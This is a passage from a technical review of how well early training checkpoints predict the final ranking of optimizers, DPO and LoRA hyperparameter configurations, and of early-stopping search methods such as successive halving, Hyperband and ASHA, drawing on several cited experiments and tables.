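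Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to missing learning-rate decay and missing repetition of the data, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Single-answer accuracies between 1% and 3% are also based on few solved problems. The comparison covers only one training recipe at different lengths, so it shows that checkpoints understate a recipe's performance by varying amounts, but not that the ranking of two competing methods changes.

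The main evidence for changes in ranking comes from optimizers, the rules that turn the errors on a batch into changes to the weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual choice for language models, with ten alternatives on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately because a setting that suits one can handicap another. The paper reports that the loss curves of different optimizers may cross several times during learning-rate decay, and recommends comparing only final checkpoints. It cites an earlier comparison on models similar to BERT and T5, which also found that the order can flip as the learning rate falls.

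Wen and colleagues don't count how often this happens, and they don't attribute every misleading early result to learning-rate decay. Many optimizers reduce the loss quickly at first and then level off. The example they plot shows this for a change in weight decay, which is unrelated to learning-rate decay, and not for two different optimizers. The study is strong evidence that crossings occur between carefully tuned optimizers, but weaker evidence about how many the schedule causes.

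Some crossings come well before the end of training. In *ZEMA*, Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026) pretrained a model with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, using AdamW and a new optimizer that needs less memory. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. AdamW was ahead by 21.5 points at 0.26 billion tokens, but the new optimizer had overtaken it by about 1.1 billion tokens and finished 0.61 points ahead. They don't attribute the crossing to learning-rate decay. The new optimizer's advantage did not carry over to their LoRA fine-tuning runs, where the two finished within 0.05 points of each other and AdamW was slightly ahead in all sixteen comparisons.

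For that reason, crossings seen in pretraining may not recur in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also often uses lower learning rates, which should make the fluctuation smaller.

### Complete short runs

One remedy is to give each candidate a separate short run whose schedule finishes at the point of comparison. However, little of that computation carries over to the full run. Training ten candidates for 20% of the planned length uses as much compute as two full runs, and the top-ranked candidate normally has to start again because its learning rate has already fallen to almost zero.

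The team also has to tune each method for the short run. Wen and colleagues listed the sensitive settings of ten optimizers, and for all ten the best learning rate changed with model size or the amount of data. Settings copied from a long run can therefore put a method at a disadvantage in a short one, and settings tuned for a short run may suffer from short-horizon bias if the team reuses them for a long one.

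Even with complete schedules and careful tuning, the winner can depend on the length of the run. Wen and colleagues measured training length in multiples of a standard recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. Muon, an optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting them one by one, did best at one to four times that amount. At eight times, Soap and Kron, two other matrix-based optimizers, overtook it. Soap also beat Muon at sixteen times on a model with 300 million parameters. Missing learning-rate decay can't explain this reversal, since every run completed its schedule. A short run can show which method is best for short training, but a late-improving method may need more steps whatever the schedule.

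### Decay branches and averaged weights

A remedy that takes less compute is to train every candidate at a constant learning rate and branch off a copy whenever a comparison is due. The team lowers the copy's learning rate to zero, scores the copy, and continues the original run from the checkpoint where the copy began. Suppose a comparison is due at half the planned length, and decay takes up the last 20% of the training to that point. The copy then leaves the main run at 40% of the planned length and adds a tenth of a full run, while a separate complete run to the same point would add half.

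Experiments by Wu and colleagues show why decaying the learning rate on a branch before scoring can help. On the noisy quadratic problem, low learning rates scored better when measured directly after a number of steps at a fixed rate. Higher rates scored better when 50 steps of decay followed the same steps. However, the branch estimates only what the method has achieved so far, not how fast it would improve with more training, so it doesn't help with a method that has barely started to learn. It also needs a schedule with a long constant phase, which a cosine schedule lacks. Researchers can avoid the extra training by predicting the final loss from a partial run, but they must then rely on a fitted curve.

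Averaging the weights takes even less compute. An exponential moving average (EMA) is a second copy of the weights that moves slightly towards the current ones after every step. Much of the fluctuation cancels out in the average, so the averaged model often scores better than the current one without any learning-rate decay. The second copy takes up memory but adds almost no training time. However, the average lags while a model is improving quickly, because it still contains older, worse weights. A longer average removes more of the fluctuation but can make a fast-learning method look worse than it is.

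*Training for the Model You Return* (Au and Block, 2026) tests decay branches and averaging together. Its optimizer, PACE, pulls the weights towards their running average at each AdamW update and returns the averaged model. Au and Block describe the loss as a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. At a constant learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides as they move along the valley, and learning-rate decay mostly brings them down to the floor. The end of a decay branch therefore estimates how low the floor is at that point in training. If the averaged model already matches the branch, decay would add little beyond averaging.

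They first pretrained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and compared AdamW branches with the averaged PACE model at a constant rate:

| Share of the token budget | AdamW after decay | PACE at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.721 | 3.707 |
| 75% | 3.597 | 3.595 |
| 100% | 3.530 | 3.534 |

The two sets of losses differ by at most 0.014. The fine-tuning experiments used SFT to train a model with 135 million parameters on a collection of conversations. The AdamW branches ended at losses of 1.277, 1.233 and 1.205, while PACE reached 1.153 at a constant learning rate. Every branch had a higher final loss than PACE at the same budget, and the gap was wider at the higher of the two learning rates.

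Au and Block conclude that the PACE curve reflects performance after decay at every step, but their other pretraining results suggest that this is too strong. The best PACE runs reached a three-seed mean of 3.537 at a constant rate and 3.507 with decay, so even with model averaging, the constant-rate result understated what PACE could achieve by 0.03. That gap is enough to affect a ranking, because AdamW with decay reached 3.531, which nearly ties with PACE at a constant rate but is clearly behind PACE with decay. Model averaging reduced the distortion but did not remove it, so comparing a decayed run with an undecayed one would still have been unfair.

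In one case, an early comparison of fine-tuning runs would have been right. On three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, PACE had a lower validation loss than AdamW at every step, whether AdamW used a constant rate or a WSD schedule. The difference was larger than the variation between three seeds. These runs compare optimizers within SFT and measure loss, not task accuracy, so they don't show whether DPO and RL methods would also keep their order.

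A constant learning rate combined with averaging makes checkpoints more comparable, but it doesn't make the ranking stable. Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026), in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, chose this combination because a decaying schedule would have put checkpoints at different points on the decay curve. They also wanted to avoid mistaking a loss curve flattened by a falling learning rate for convergence. They trained small code models from scratch for 40 epochs (passes through the data) with three seeds. A model that reuses the same two layers and a larger 20-layer model still swapped ranks twice. The second swap happened because the larger model overfitted and its validation loss rose, while the smaller model's loss held steady.

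### When averaging changes the winner

Averaging can itself change which model is best. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) describes cases in which one model beats another until both go through the same treatment after training. These treatments include averaging the weights from successive epochs and ensembling, which averages the predictions of separately trained models.

One of their experiments compared constant, exponentially decaying and cosine learning rates for networks trained to classify land use in satellite images. The constant rate gave the worst results for single models but the best after averaging or ensembling. They suggest that averaging and ensembling help more at a constant rate because the models vary more. Fluctuation similarly hides the good underlying solution of method X in the example above.

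The same treatments changed the best training length and model size. On a set of photographs with about 40% of the labels wrong, the error rate was lowest around epoch 5 for single networks and around epoch 60 for an ensemble of averaged networks. The best width was 10 units for single networks and 50 for the ensemble. Ranjan and colleagues trace the effect to the wrong labels. Predictions on mislabelled training images changed between epochs about twice as often as predictions on correctly labelled ones, and averaging weakens patterns that keep changing while preserving those the networks have learned reliably. Reversal was strongest on noisy data, so a fine-tuning set with clean answers may show less of it.

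They propose applying the treatment at every validation check and choosing models by the treated scores. In a test on an instruction-tuning dataset, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by more than 1.5 points compared with choosing the models first and treating them afterwards. A team that plans to release an averaged model should therefore rank averaged models from the start, since the raw checkpoints may rank differently.

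## How well have early rankings predicted final ones in fine-tuning?

Slow starts, late declines and unfinished schedules can all make an early ranking wrong. The most detailed measurements of how often this happens in fine-tuning come from the DPO experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, who scored whole grids of configurations at checkpoints throughout training. Their results show how well early rankings work for two settings of one algorithm, but don't test whether DPO, RL and other algorithms keep their early order.

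### Five model sizes, two settings

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT, then DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs. The experimenters ran the same nine configurations at every size, combining learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added more configurations at each size to cover the learning rates that looked promising there.

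On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst configurations were 295 points apart in Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses, so the best would beat the worst in about 85% of head-to-head comparisons. DPO itself improved on the SFT model by 176 points, but the worst configurations ended below the SFT model.

Mahadik and colleagues used eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks, in which another language model judged answers to open-ended requests. The other seven were static benchmarks, which have fixed answers or marking rules and cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. The researchers converted each score to standard deviations above or below the average configuration, then took the mean, so the static benchmarks carry seven elevenths of the weight in the overall score.

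They then repeated the nine shared configurations on UltraFeedback, a smaller dataset with 60,000 training pairs. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the final ranking and the ranking about 30% of the way through training. That point is step 600 on the main dataset, where the rankings use all eleven benchmarks, and step 144 on UltraFeedback, where they use only the chat benchmarks. The share of swapped pairs is a rough conversion from the main correlation, assuming scores follow bell curves.

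| Parameters | Configurations, main dataset | Correlation, main dataset | Swapped pairs, main dataset | Correlation, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10 | 0.85 | 17% | 0.85 |
| 1.7 billion | 10 | 0.90 | 14% | 0.72 |
| 4 billion | 18 | 0.85 | 17% | 0.75 |
| 8 billion | 15 | 0.76 | 22% | 0.67 |
| 14 billion | 17 | 0.63 | 28% | 0.65 |

The partial runs were informative at every model size, but for the largest model, more than a quarter of the pairs probably changed order after step 600.

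The learning-rate schedule may help explain why rankings after 30% of the steps predicted the final ones so well. The rate rose over the first tenth of training, then fell linearly to zero. The runs had applied about 10% of their total learning rate, summed over all steps, by step 200, when the rise was ending, and about 45% by step 600, the 30% mark. At step 200, the chat rankings for the two largest models still agreed poorly with their final rankings.

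The decline in correlation with model size is less certain than the table suggests. If the configurations are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.86 for the largest model's correlation of 0.63, and roughly 0.6 to 0.98 for the 1.7-billion model's 0.90. The range of learning rates also differs between models. The highest rate is 50 times the lowest at 14 billion parameters, compared with 8 times for the two smallest models, and runs at very low rates may make most of their improvement after step 600. On UltraFeedback, though, every size had the same nine configurations, and the correlation was again lowest for the two largest models.

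### Changes between checkpoints

Agreement with the final ranking rose unevenly. On UltraFeedback, the chat ranking of configurations for the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final one at step 96, about a fifth of the way through training, so it was little better than chance. By step 144 the correlation was 0.72. On the main dataset, however, the overall ranking for the same model was already very stable at the first checkpoint.

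Each configuration had only one training seed, so the dip at step 96 could reflect real changes in ranking or chance. Small grids also make the correlation unstable. If the first and last of nine configurations swap places and the other seven keep theirs, Spearman's correlation drops from 1 to -0.07. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using early scores to decide which candidates to train further, and advise against a fixed stopping point for all models.

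### Finding the best configuration

A team usually needs the best configuration, not a full ranking. At 4 billion parameters, the configuration with the highest overall score at step 600 also finished first, so choosing it would have given a normalised regret of zero. Copying the best configuration from the 1.7-billion model would have given a regret of 1.00, the maximum. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first regret was calculated over all 18 configurations and the second over only the nine that the two models shared.

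Copying a configuration from one model size to another sometimes worked. The configuration chosen at 0.6 billion parameters had zero regret at 1.7 billion. But closeness in size did not predict success, and the configuration chosen at 4 billion had a regret of 0.78 at 14 billion. Copying between datasets was just as risky. For the two largest models, the best of the nine shared configurations on the main dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback. Choosing a configuration from a partial run on the target model and data therefore looks safer than copying one from another model or dataset, even when the early ranking is imperfect.

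The zero regret at 4 billion parameters is a favourable case. The best checkpoint for choosing a configuration differed between model sizes, and later checkpoints did not always give better choices. In the Llama experiments, the configuration leading at step 400 was the eventual winner at 3 and 8 billion parameters, but at 1 billion it had a regret of 0.145. The 1-billion model's eventual winner first took the lead at step 1,400, and the leader changed again at the last checkpoint before the end.

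Even the final winner depends on the mix of benchmarks. The experimenters repeatedly drew random sets of eleven benchmarks from the original eleven, with some counted more than once and others left out. Among the nine shared configurations, the original winner stayed first in 48% to 71% of these sets, depending on model size. A different configuration chosen early may therefore be better under another reasonable mix of benchmarks.

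### Validation loss and benchmark scores

Validation loss was a poor guide to benchmark scores in these experiments, even at the end of training, though it is tempting to use for early comparisons because it takes little compute and changes smoothly. Choosing the configuration with the lowest final validation loss gave a mean normalised regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 overall. A random choice would average 0.50 if scores were evenly spread between the best and the worst. For the smallest model, the configuration with the lowest loss had the worst chat score.

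Part of the problem lies in the loss itself. For each pair of answers, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(βm)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The margin m is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Two models with the same margins have different losses if their β differs, so a lower loss need not mean a better model.

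Even among configurations with the same β, the correlation between the ranking by loss and the ranking by overall score ranged from -0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. Mahadik and colleagues also tried ranking by the share of training pairs with a positive margin, which doesn't change when β rescales the margins. With β held fixed, this ranking matched the one by overall score almost perfectly for the two smallest models (0.95 and 1.00), but the correlations for the larger models were between -0.40 and 0.11.

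Loss did better in a preliminary set of runs that covered much larger values of both settings and started from SFT models trained with a different loss. The configuration with the lowest loss had a mean regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat benchmarks. Loss may be more useful for ruling out very poor settings than for choosing between plausible ones. However, the two sets of runs differ in too many ways to establish this.

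Final rankings also differ between benchmarks. The next table gives the average correlation between final rankings for pairs of chat benchmarks and for pairs of static benchmarks. The last column compares the combined chat rankings from two different language models that judged the same answers.

| Parameters | Pairs of chat benchmarks | Pairs of static benchmarks | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
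| 0.6 billion | 0.47 | 0.03 | -0.27 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8 billion | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 | -0.10 | 0.95 |

Chat benchmarks agreed with one another much more than static ones did. Static benchmarks test different abilities, so they can all be sound and still rank the same configurations very differently. The best settings also differed between the two groups. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best chat score came from a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the best static score came from 4 × 10⁻⁶.

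Agreement among chat benchmarks doesn't prove that they measure quality, since different judges may share biases. For the smallest model, the two judges disagreed. An early ranking can therefore predict one judge's final ranking very well even if another judge would order the same models differently.

### Simulated searches

Mahadik and colleagues also simulated searches for good configurations to test whether partial runs save compute. The simulations used the recorded scores instead of new training. Because the searches could propose any learning rate and β within the tested range, the researchers had to estimate scores for configurations they had never trained. They did this in four ways: with a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface to the recorded scores, and with the nearest one, three or five recorded configurations.

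They compared four search methods with random search. ASHA, a form of successive halving, stopped about half of the remaining candidates at steps 400, 800 and 1,600. BOHB combines this kind of early stopping with a model that proposes new configurations. TPE and CQR also propose configurations based on earlier results, but they train every candidate to the end.

Each search could run two candidates at a time, for a total of eight times the duration of a full run. The table shows the gain in final chat score over random search, in the standardised units described above, averaged over five model sizes and 25 repetitions. An asterisk marks gains whose 95% interval excludes zero.

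| Source of estimates | TPE | CQR | ASHA | BOHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.08* | 0.10* |
| Nearest configuration | 0.04 | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Nearest three | 0.06* | 0.11* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Nearest five | 0.09* | 0.16* | 0.02 | 0.06* |

Partial runs helped, but searches that used them did not consistently beat searches that trained every candidate to the end. CQR was the only method with a clear gain under all four kinds of estimate. The gains also varied with model size. With the Gaussian process, ASHA gained 0.29 for the 14-billion-parameter model, more than any other method, and nothing for the 8-billion-parameter model. When there was only enough time for one full run, no method clearly differed from random search, because the time usually ran out before the methods could adapt.

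The simulated budgets covered training but not evaluation, which took about 29% of the compute in the actual experiments. ASHA and BOHB need scores from intermediate checkpoints, so their real savings would be smaller. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026) reports that, in its fine-tuning experiments, searches that fitted one model to partial and full runs together performed poorly. The paper says this is because a Gaussian process often can't capture how the scores of partial and full runs are related.

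### Early loss in LoRA tuning

*ALTO* (2026), which describes a system for tuning LoRA runs, reports useful rankings much earlier in training. In experiments on seven combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between early loss and final validation performance was below 0.5 after 2% of training but settled above 0.7 by 5%. The top quarter of configurations at 5% included 60% to 80% of the final top quarter and, in all seven cases, the eventual best configuration.

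That result supports using early comparisons to narrow down a set of candidates, although doing so would have eliminated 20% to 40% of the strongest ones. It doesn't show that LoRA rankings settle sooner than DPO rankings. The LoRA correlation, just above 0.7, is lower than four of the five DPO correlations on the main dataset, and predicting validation performance from loss is probably easier than predicting an average of eleven benchmarks. Like the DPO experiments, the LoRA experiments compare settings of one method.

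### Stable overall, unstable at the top

The layouts in *Super Apriel* kept their order far better than the DPO configurations did, with correlations above 0.98 from the first checkpoint measured. This is probably partly because the layouts belong to one network, and any two share about 80% of their active parameters. Each training step picks a component for each layer at random, and an improvement in one component helps every layout that uses it. The scores also cover a wide range, because quality falls as components that need less compute replace full attention, which compares every token with all the earlier ones.

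For the 15-billion-parameter model, the first checkpoint was probably not very early either. The number of steps suggests that the measurements began in the second stage of training. By then, two of the four components had trained on 197 billion tokens, and the other two had come directly from the model that the network was learning to imitate.

The order was less stable among the best layouts, which the developers also compared within groups of 200 that needed similar resources to run. More than half of the ten best layouts at early checkpoints were still among the ten best at the end, and nearly all of the best 50 stayed in the best 50. But the exact order at the top fluctuated in the 15-billion-parameter model and not in the 0.5-billion-parameter one, so a trial on the smaller model would have made the larger model's ranking look more stable than it was.

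*Super Apriel* also reports one training method overtaking another. After choosing a few promising layouts of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the developers continued training in three ways: on only the chosen layouts, on random layouts, and on each about half the time. The chosen layouts improved faster at first when training focused on them, but random training caught up and ended with a higher score on those same layouts. An early comparison would have picked the wrong method, even though the ranking of the layouts hardly changed during random training. This result comes from one small model learning to imitate another, so it is weak evidence of how often fine-tuning methods overtake each other.

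### An order set early in the last stage

Different training methods can also keep their order. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model in three stages: pretraining on web text, further training on texts about music, and fine-tuning on instructions. The baseline used music texts only in the second stage, while four interventions also mixed them into pretraining. Three of the four also changed the second stage, one by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout), one by repeating some web text (replay), and one by doing both.

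The experimenters judged five interventions by the trade-off between learning the instructions and retaining what the model had learned about music, both measured by loss. The ranking was clear 6% of the way through the last stage and did not change afterward. Just before that stage, however, models with and without early exposure to music texts had performed almost equally on those texts.

For each intervention, Feng and colleagues tried twelve combinations of learning rates and compared only the best trade-offs. The learning rates representing a method at 6% of the stage could therefore differ from those at 100%, which should reduce short-horizon bias. The evidence is a series of plots for one sequence of datasets, and no rank correlation is given. At this model size, adding replay to early exposure barely changed the trade-off, so the order of those two interventions is not very informative.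 All five interventions used the same supervised training in the last stage but started from different models, so the result is weaker evidence about methods that differ in the stage being compared.

### When early rankings may hold

None of these experiments isolates what makes an early ranking reliable, but comparing them suggests that wide gaps and similar curve shapes both help. A simple model shows how. A candidate's final score is its early score plus its later gain. If early scores have standard deviation s_E, later gains have standard deviation s_G, and the correlation between the two is r, then the correlation between early and final scores is

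(s_E + r s_G) / √(s_E² + s_G² + 2 r s_E s_G)

This is the correlation of the scores and not of the ranks, but the two are usually close.

If later gains are unrelated to early scores (r = 0) and vary only a fifth as much, the correlation between early and final scores is 0.98. Among candidates whose early scores are only a fifth as spread out, as might be true of the leaders, the gains vary as much as the early scores, and the correlation falls to 0.71. The same later changes can therefore leave the overall ranking almost intact and still reorder the candidates that matter most, which resembles the pattern in *Super Apriel*.

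Wide gaps can also make early rankings look more useful than they are. The DPO grids contained configurations that ended below the SFT model, and spotting these early raises the correlation without helping anyone choose between good configurations.

Later gains vary little when methods have similarly shaped curves. The DPO configurations share an algorithm, a dataset and a schedule, and the models of Feng and colleagues all received the same last stage. Methods that learn in different ways probably vary more in their later gains, so a comparison between, say, DPO and RL would likely show lower correlations than the DPO configurations did.

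When methods improve late, candidates with low early scores tend to gain more, so r, the correlation between early scores and later gains, becomes negative. If early scores and later gains vary equally, the correlation between early and final scores falls from 0.71 when r is 0 to 0.45 when r is -0.6. If the gains vary twice as much as the early scores and r is still -0.6, it falls to -0.12, and the early ranking is slightly worse than a random one.

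The same algorithm can also produce differently shaped learning curves when the training data change. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* reports that more fine-tuning can lower performance when the data mixture poorly matches the task. A model trained on such a mixture could lead at an early checkpoint and then decline while one trained on a better mixture keeps improving.

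## What is lost when weak early scorers are dropped?

A misleading early ranking does no lasting harm while every candidate is still training. Dropping the weak early scorers makes the mistake permanent and usually hides it, because nobody learns how the dropped candidates would have finished. How much is lost depends mainly on when the first candidates are dropped and whether the pool contains others nearly as good as the best one.

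### Successive halving with 16 candidates

Successive halving began as a way to find the best of several options with random payoffs. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applied it to choosing training settings. Each round gives the remaining candidates an equal amount of training and then drops the worst half. The rest continue from where they stopped.

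Suppose a team has 16 candidates and a full run takes 16 units of compute:

| Round | Candidates in training | Trained up to | Compute added | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 unit | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 units | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 units | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 units | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 units | 8 | 1 |

The total is 48 units, compared with 256 for training every method to the end. If every score needs a complete learning-rate schedule, the remaining methods restart training in each round and the total rises to 80.

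A candidate has to be in the top half at all four cuts to win. The two invented methods from the first section show how hard this can be for a slow starter. If one unit is 1,000 GPU-hours, the slow starter trails by five points at 1 unit and by three at 2 units, then leads by one point at 4 units and finishes 12 points ahead.

Now suppose that five of the 16 candidates follow the faster curve, one is the slow starter, and the other ten score below both curves throughout. The slow starter ranks sixth at both cuts. It survives the first, but the second keeps only four candidates, so the team drops it shortly before it would have taken the lead. With three fast rivals instead of five, it would have ranked fourth, passed both cuts and won. Its survival depends on the number of fast starters in the pool, which is unrelated to how well it would finish.

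### Later first cuts and shorter waits

With a fixed budget, a team can train many candidates briefly or a few for longer. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) explains when each choice makes sense. Two candidates are certain to be in the right order once each score differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final scores. If the candidates learn slowly or their final scores are close, that point comes later, which favours training fewer candidates for longer. For the invented pair, it comes at about 8.6 units. The curves cross earlier, at 3.5, but the rule allows for the worst case.

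Nobody knows the curves in advance, so Hyperband runs successive halving several times with different first cuts. Each of these runs is a bracket. For a full run of 16 units, its formulas give five brackets:

| Candidates | First cut | Fully trained | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 unit | 1 | 48 |
| 10 | 2 units | 1 | 46 |
| 7 | 4 units | 1 | 48 |
| 5 | 8 units | 2 | 56 |
| 5 | None | 5 | 80 |

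Together, the brackets test 43 candidates using 278 units, whereas running all 43 in full would take 688. In tests on neural networks and other learners, Li and colleagues found that Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular search methods that use earlier results to choose new settings.

Hyperband only partly protects methods that improve late. Of the 43 places, 17 are in brackets that make no cut before 4 units, by which point the slow starter leads. Hyperband fills its brackets with randomly drawn settings, so similar settings are likely to appear in several brackets. A team comparing five distinct algorithms has no such duplicates, so it would have to deliberately place the algorithms it expects to start slowly in a bracket with a late first cut.

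Both procedures also waste time when they run on many machines, because a round ends only when its slowest candidate has finished, and machines that finish early stand idle. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two machines and four candidates. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) removed the wait with asynchronous successive halving, or ASHA. Whenever a machine is free, ASHA continues training a candidate that ranks high enough among those that have reached the same stage so far, or starts a new candidate if there is none. In an example with nine machines, nine candidates and stages of 1, 3 and 9 units, the first fully trained candidate appears after about 1.4 times the length of a full run, compared with three times when the same procedure runs on a single machine.

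ASHA decides before all the scores are in, so it continues some candidates that it would have stopped had it waited. Li and colleagues estimate that the number of these errors is roughly the square root of the number of candidates tested, or about 10 in 100 and 100 in 10,000. The errors waste compute but don't remove a good candidate. ASHA can also resume a candidate it passed over earlier if enough newcomers score worse. But it still ranks that candidate at that stage by the same early score, so it fixes the scheduling but still misranks slow starters. Its gains in the simulated DPO searches were small.

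### Stopping after one epoch

Dropping weak candidates very early can work well. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) trained every candidate for one epoch (one pass through the training data), trained the three best to 100 epochs, and kept the best of those. Each search drew 200 random configurations of fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. They repeated the search ten times on each of 17 tasks, 4 that predict numbers and 13 that predict categories, from handwritten digits to credit risk.

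This kind of search, which drops weak early scorers, takes 500 epochs of training, compared with 20,000 for training all 200 candidates to the end. The final network was about as good as the one from full training on many tasks, but significantly worse on at least four of the classification tasks.

Egele and colleagues also tried successive halving and two methods that extrapolate learning curves, each at several levels of aggressiveness. They compared these with stopping every candidate after the same number of epochs, from 1 to 100. The fixed stopping point offered the best range of trade-offs between compute and final performance on 16 of the 17 tasks, so deciding separately for each candidate whether to continue added little.

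The paper identifies crossing curves as the main threat to its approach, but doesn't report how often curves crossed. Its plots of 500 curves per task, coloured by final rank, show that some of the networks that finished best were already among the best after one epoch. This doesn't establish that curves rarely cross. The search succeeds if one excellent candidate is in the early top three, even if many others are in the wrong order.

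This result is hard to apply to a comparison of fine-tuning methods. Among 200 random configurations, several are likely to be nearly as good as the best, so dropping one that starts slowly does little harm. But if the pool has only five algorithms and the one that improves late is dropped, none of the others can replace it. The random pools also contained many failures. On three classification tasks, about 80% of the networks did worse than always predicting the most common category, and one epoch may be enough to spot those.

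One epoch was also only 1% of these runs. In the DPO runs that Mahadik and colleagues studied, 1% of training is about step 20, when the learning rate has barely begun to rise. Those runs lasted only one epoch, so stopping them after one epoch would not shorten them.

### When crossings are common

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested successive halving on two groups of five conventional classifiers, chosen from a database of learning curves. The classifiers in one group rarely overtake one another, while those in the other often do. Successive halving started with 16 training examples per classifier, then dropped the weakest and gave the others more examples.

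With an early start, the procedure almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm in the group with few crossings. In the group with many crossings, it missed both in about 80% of cases, which is worse than the 60% expected from choosing at random among five algorithms. Starting with 59 examples narrowed the difference between the groups.

Yan and colleagues selected the groups by how often their curves cross, so the experiment measures how much damage crossings do, not how common they are. The curves also run over training-set size rather than training steps, so a weak early score reflects too little data rather than unfinished training. The result therefore supports later cuts in general but doesn't show which step of a fine-tuning run is late enough. However, the experiment compares different algorithms, which few of the fine-tuning experiments do.

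A method can also look late-improving because of how the team prepared its data. In some of the database's curves for the neural network, the error dropped suddenly once the training set reached a certain size. Rescaling the inputs consistently removed these jumps.

Waiting longer can give a worse ranking. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, studied nine collections of recorded training runs for image classifiers. In one collection, 192 ResNet-18 networks of different widths were trained for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Kendall's correlation between their current and final rankings was 0.814 at epoch 10, fell to 0.551 at epoch 50, and rose to nearly 1 towards the end. The share of network pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from about 9% at epoch 10 to 22% at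 epoch 50.

Städeli and colleagues don't explain the dip. Width was varied on purpose in this collection to obtain networks that learn in different ways, so it may be an unusually hard case. In another collection, 1,000 small networks differ only in their seeds. Between the first two checkpoints, there were 23,817 swaps in which one network led by at least two percentage points before and the other led by at least that much after. There were 74 such swaps in the next interval, 1 in the one after, and none later. Many ranks kept changing, but only among networks that were nearly tied.

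The accuracy lost by dropping weak early scorers varied between collections of networks. The experimenters simulated pruning that began between 7% and 50% of the way through training. Every five epochs, the procedure ranked the remaining networks by current accuracy and kept a fixed share, between 10% and 90% depending on the test. In six collections of small convolutional networks, the best survivor ended 0.5 percentage points below the best network in the pool. In the three collections that varied the width of larger networks, the average gap was 6.4 points.

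### Can prediction rescue slow starters?

If current scores mislead, a team could rank candidates by predicted final scores instead. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues tested this in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (2025), using networks that predict clicks on online advertisements. They recorded 512 training runs for each of three network designs and simulated successive halving on random sets of 256 runs, with no cuts in the first 10% of training. They used a Gaussian process to predict the rest of each candidate's learning curve from its scores so far, its settings, and the complete curves of other candidates.

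The predictions were competitive, but they required 8 to 64 complete curves, which alone used 3% to 25% of the compute needed to run all 256 candidates in full. Using the same compute to keep more candidates to the end, with cuts based on current scores, led to lower regret in every experiment. Standard successive halving retained the best candidate in all 100 trials when it kept 32 or more finalists. Lin and colleagues suggest that predictions could be worthwhile for a team that already has complete curves from earlier work.

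Städeli and colleagues ran pruning experiments that come close to that situation. They trained their predictors on finished runs from each collection and applied them to other runs from the same collection. The table shows the accuracy lost through pruning, in percentage points, for the three difficult collections. ViT stands for vision transformer, and CIFAR-10 is another set of small images.

| Candidates ranked by | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT |
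|---|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 3.87 | 2.49 | 12.67 |
| Simple curves fitted to each run | 4.61 | 2.23 | 13.51 |
| Predictor trained on accuracy and loss histories | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Same predictor, with statistics of the weights | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Fitting a curve to each run separately helped little or made the results worse. The large improvement came from learning how other runs in the collection had developed. Adding statistics of the network's weights, such as their average and spread, removed most of what was left.

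The zeros in the last row may not show that the predictor learned anything about how training unfolds. The networks in these collections differ mainly in width, which statistics of the weights can reveal, so the predictor may only have linked width to final performance. As Städeli and colleagues point out, a fair test would compare it with a predictor that is given the configuration from the start. They also didn't repeat the experiments with different seeds or count the compute used to train the predictors.

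A more elaborate predictor, which used a transformer to process the weights, lost 28 points on the ViT collection, more than twice the loss from using current accuracy. Predicting accuracy only five epochs ahead gave no reliable gain in the difficult collections. In the six easy collections, no learned predictor improved on current accuracy by more than 0.13 points.

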